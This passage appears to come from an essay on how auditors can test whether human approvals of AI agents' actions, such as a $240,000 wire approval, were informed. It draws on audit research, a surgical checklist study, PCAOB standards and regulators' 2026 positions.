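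The easiest way to test a sampled approval is to check only that the sign-off exists. Financial auditors have argued for years about what else to ask for. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports 32 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and with those companies' outside auditors. The interviews covered reviews in which a manager checks figures or estimates for errors, similar to Chen's review of a wire. The paper concludes that a reviewer's initials show that the reviewer saw the document, but provide "no evidence of the quality of the review that took place".

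Asking for more paperwork didn't solve the problem. The companies said their auditors wanted every step and discussion written down, and that each detailed record led to more questions and then more records. Fogarty and colleagues recommend that auditors watch reviews take place and interview the people who do them. Some companies already invite their auditors to the meetings where managers discuss key assumptions.

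The eight companies volunteered for the study, and organisations representing audit firms and finance executives supported it. Both groups have reasons to want less paperwork. But the argument is even stronger for AI agents, because they can write the paperwork themselves.

Watching people work also has limits. In its evidence standard, the PCAOB notes that an observation covers only the moment when it happens, and that people may behave differently when watched. If an auditor sits beside Chen for a morning, Chen will probably open every contract. That shows that Chen knows how to review a payment, but not that Chen did so in March. Fogarty and colleagues also warn that managers might settle everything beforehand in a meeting the auditor doesn't attend.

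In surgery, researchers have directly compared a record with what people did. Many hospitals use a checklist that the surgical team is supposed to say aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. A nurse had ticked off the items in each patient's electronic record, and video and audio recordings showed what the team had said.

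According to the records, the teams completed 89% of the items. According to the recordings, they completed 47%. The gap varied widely between items:

| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 39 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Patient's identity, before incision | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Site of the operation, before incision | 45 of 45 | 34 of 45 |
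| Risk of heavy blood loss | 31 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Introduction of the team | 43 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges, at the end | 42 of 42 | 15 of 36 |

(The totals in the last row differ because the records showed the final round of checks in 42 operations, but the recordings showed it in only 36.)

The 47% partly reflects strict scoring, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff checked the anaesthesia machines but rarely announced it. Staff also counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the surgeon finished closing the wound, when someone could still have left a sponge behind. So some ticks represent work that people did silently or too early. Other ticks, such as those for team introductions, are harder to excuse because an introduction has to be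 spoken.

The study covered one operating room, so the gap may differ elsewhere. It still shows a problem that better sampling can't fix. An auditor who sampled the hospital's records would have reported a completion rate of about 89%, and a larger sample would only have made that misleading figure more precise. Likewise, a sample of ticked boxes on Chen's approval screen would measure only how often Chen ticks them.

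### Examining one approval

Chen's $240,000 wire is one of the 164 payments that the auditor examines individually. The first two checks need little judgement. The auditor verifies the signature against a copy of the approver directory that the company can't have altered, then compares the signed details with the bank's record of the wire. If the account or amount differs, or the wire went out before Chen approved it, the payment is a deviation regardless of what Chen was thinking. If policy required two approvals, a fault in either one makes the payment a deviation.

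The auditor then checks whether Chen was the right person to decide. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, requires the auditor to determine whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. To check authority, the auditor needs Chen's role and spending limit on that day, and the name of whoever instructed the agent. Competence is harder to establish, because a controller with 20 years' experience of budgets may never have learned to recognise a forged letter about a change of bank details.

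Next, the auditor rebuilds what Chen saw from the stored request, the attached documents and the version of the display software in use that day, preferably on the same kind of device. A laptop may show the account number next to the amount, but Chen's phone may have shown it below the "Approve" button, so Chen could have signed without scrolling down to see it.

An auditor may be unable to test an approval because the company has lost the file needed to rebuild the screen. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor should then consider the reason and ordinarily count the item as a deviation. This is harsh on a company that lost the file by accident, but a more lenient rule would reward companies for losing files that make them look bad.

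The auditor should interview Chen next, within weeks if possible, while Chen still remembers the wire. The auditor can usefully ask what would have made Chen refuse. The CAQ's summary lists a reviewer's "criteria for investigation" among the factors that determine how precise a review is. If Chen says that any difference between the invoice and the contract means a call to the supplier, the auditor can look for such calls in other cases. If Chen can't think of anything, the review probably had no purpose beyond releasing the money.

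Finally, a second reviewer decides the same request again. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. The second reviewer needs the same competence and documents as Chen, but must not see Chen's decision or learn what happened afterwards. The warning signs will seem obvious to anyone who knows that the supplier turned out to be a fraud.

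Even when the first decision is hidden, a second reviewer can guess it if they know that the sample comes from actions that ran, because somebody approved nearly all of those. The auditor should therefore mix in requests that approvers refused and some requests with planted faults.

High agreement between the two reviewers is weak evidence that they reviewed the requests carefully. If each approves 99% of requests at random, without reading any, they will still agree about 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). Disagreements are more informative. When the second reviewer refuses a request that Chen approved, a third person should read both sets of reasons and decide whether Chen missed a fault or made a defensible choice. The comparison should also allow for working conditions, because the second reviewer may have had 20 quiet minutes for a request that reached Chen at the end of a busy afternoon.

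Re-performance tests only whether Chen's decision was right. To count the approval as informed, the auditor also needs evidence that Chen had the relevant facts on the screen, looked at them and can explain the decision. If that evidence is missing, the item is a deviation even if the second reviewer would also have approved the wire. The audit report should say that the review failed, but that the payment itself may have been correct.

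### Who carries out the audit

The company's own internal auditors, an outside audit firm or a regulator could do this work.

| | Internal audit | Outside assurance | Inspection by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All systems and staff, all year | What the engagement covers, usually for a few weeks | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Independence | Works for the company | Separate firm, but the company pays it | Independent of the company |
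| Cost | Lowest for each test | High fees | High for the regulator, which can inspect few companies |
| Incentives | Wants to fix problems, but may avoid embarrassing senior managers | Wants to keep the client, but risks penalties for poor work | Wants to prevent harm, but may act mainly after a scandal |

Internal auditors are best placed to find out whether Chen pays attention. They can run planted cases all year, watch approvals at short notice and speak to the assistant who covers Chen's holidays. However, people outside the organisation have little reason to believe a favourable report from them.

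An outside firm's opinion is more credible, but the quality of the work behind it varies. Davis Polk's *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits* reported that in about 15% of the audits the PCAOB had inspected each year since 2010, the audit firm hadn't obtained enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's controls. The figure is more than a decade old, so the current rate may differ. It also covers controls that audit firms had been testing for years, and few firms have much experience testing approvals of agents' actions.

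Regulators have the strongest powers, but too few people to look at many individual approvals. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported that bank regulators have trouble hiring and are building AI agents. These agents could help check signatures and look for missing records, but a person still has to interview Chen. Inspections can also have side effects. Managers told Fogarty and colleagues that audit firms reacted to the PCAOB's inspections by demanding more documents from every client, including those the PCAOB hadn't inspected.

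Internal auditors, outside auditors and regulators work best together. US rules let an outside auditor use internal auditors' results, but the outside auditor must test that work and do more of its own testing as the risk increases. Internal auditors could test an agent's refund approvals, while the outside firm tests the approvals for large payments itself and repeats some of the internal tests. A regulator could then check the method and a few approvals.

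### What authorities do now

Outside assurance has the most developed rules today, although none were written for agents. Larger companies listed in the United States must have an outside auditor report on their controls over financial reporting. If an accounting agent's payments are large enough to affect the accounts, the auditor may well test Chen's approvals under AS 2201 and draw a sample under AS 2315. But auditors choose which controls to test, and they have no reason under these rules to look at an agent that deletes customer data or screens job applicants.

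In August, the IAASB (2026), which writes the auditing standards used in many other countries, proposed changes to its standards on audit evidence and on auditors' responses to risk. The changes include stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the new standards are unlikely to specify how to test human approvals of an agent's actions. Comments are due by 15 December, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final versions.

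*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that US and European banking regulators were scrutinising AI agents, along with banks' cybersecurity and ability to recover from disruptions. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. It sets out the FCA's expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, some from its supervision of firms.

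As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a routine programme for sampling and re-checking individual approvals of agents' actions. Regulators could use their existing powers to demand records and re-check approvals in particular cases, but they would often lack a clear rule to test the approvals against. In August, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI. Without such a policy, an examiner may be unable to tell which approvals are missing.
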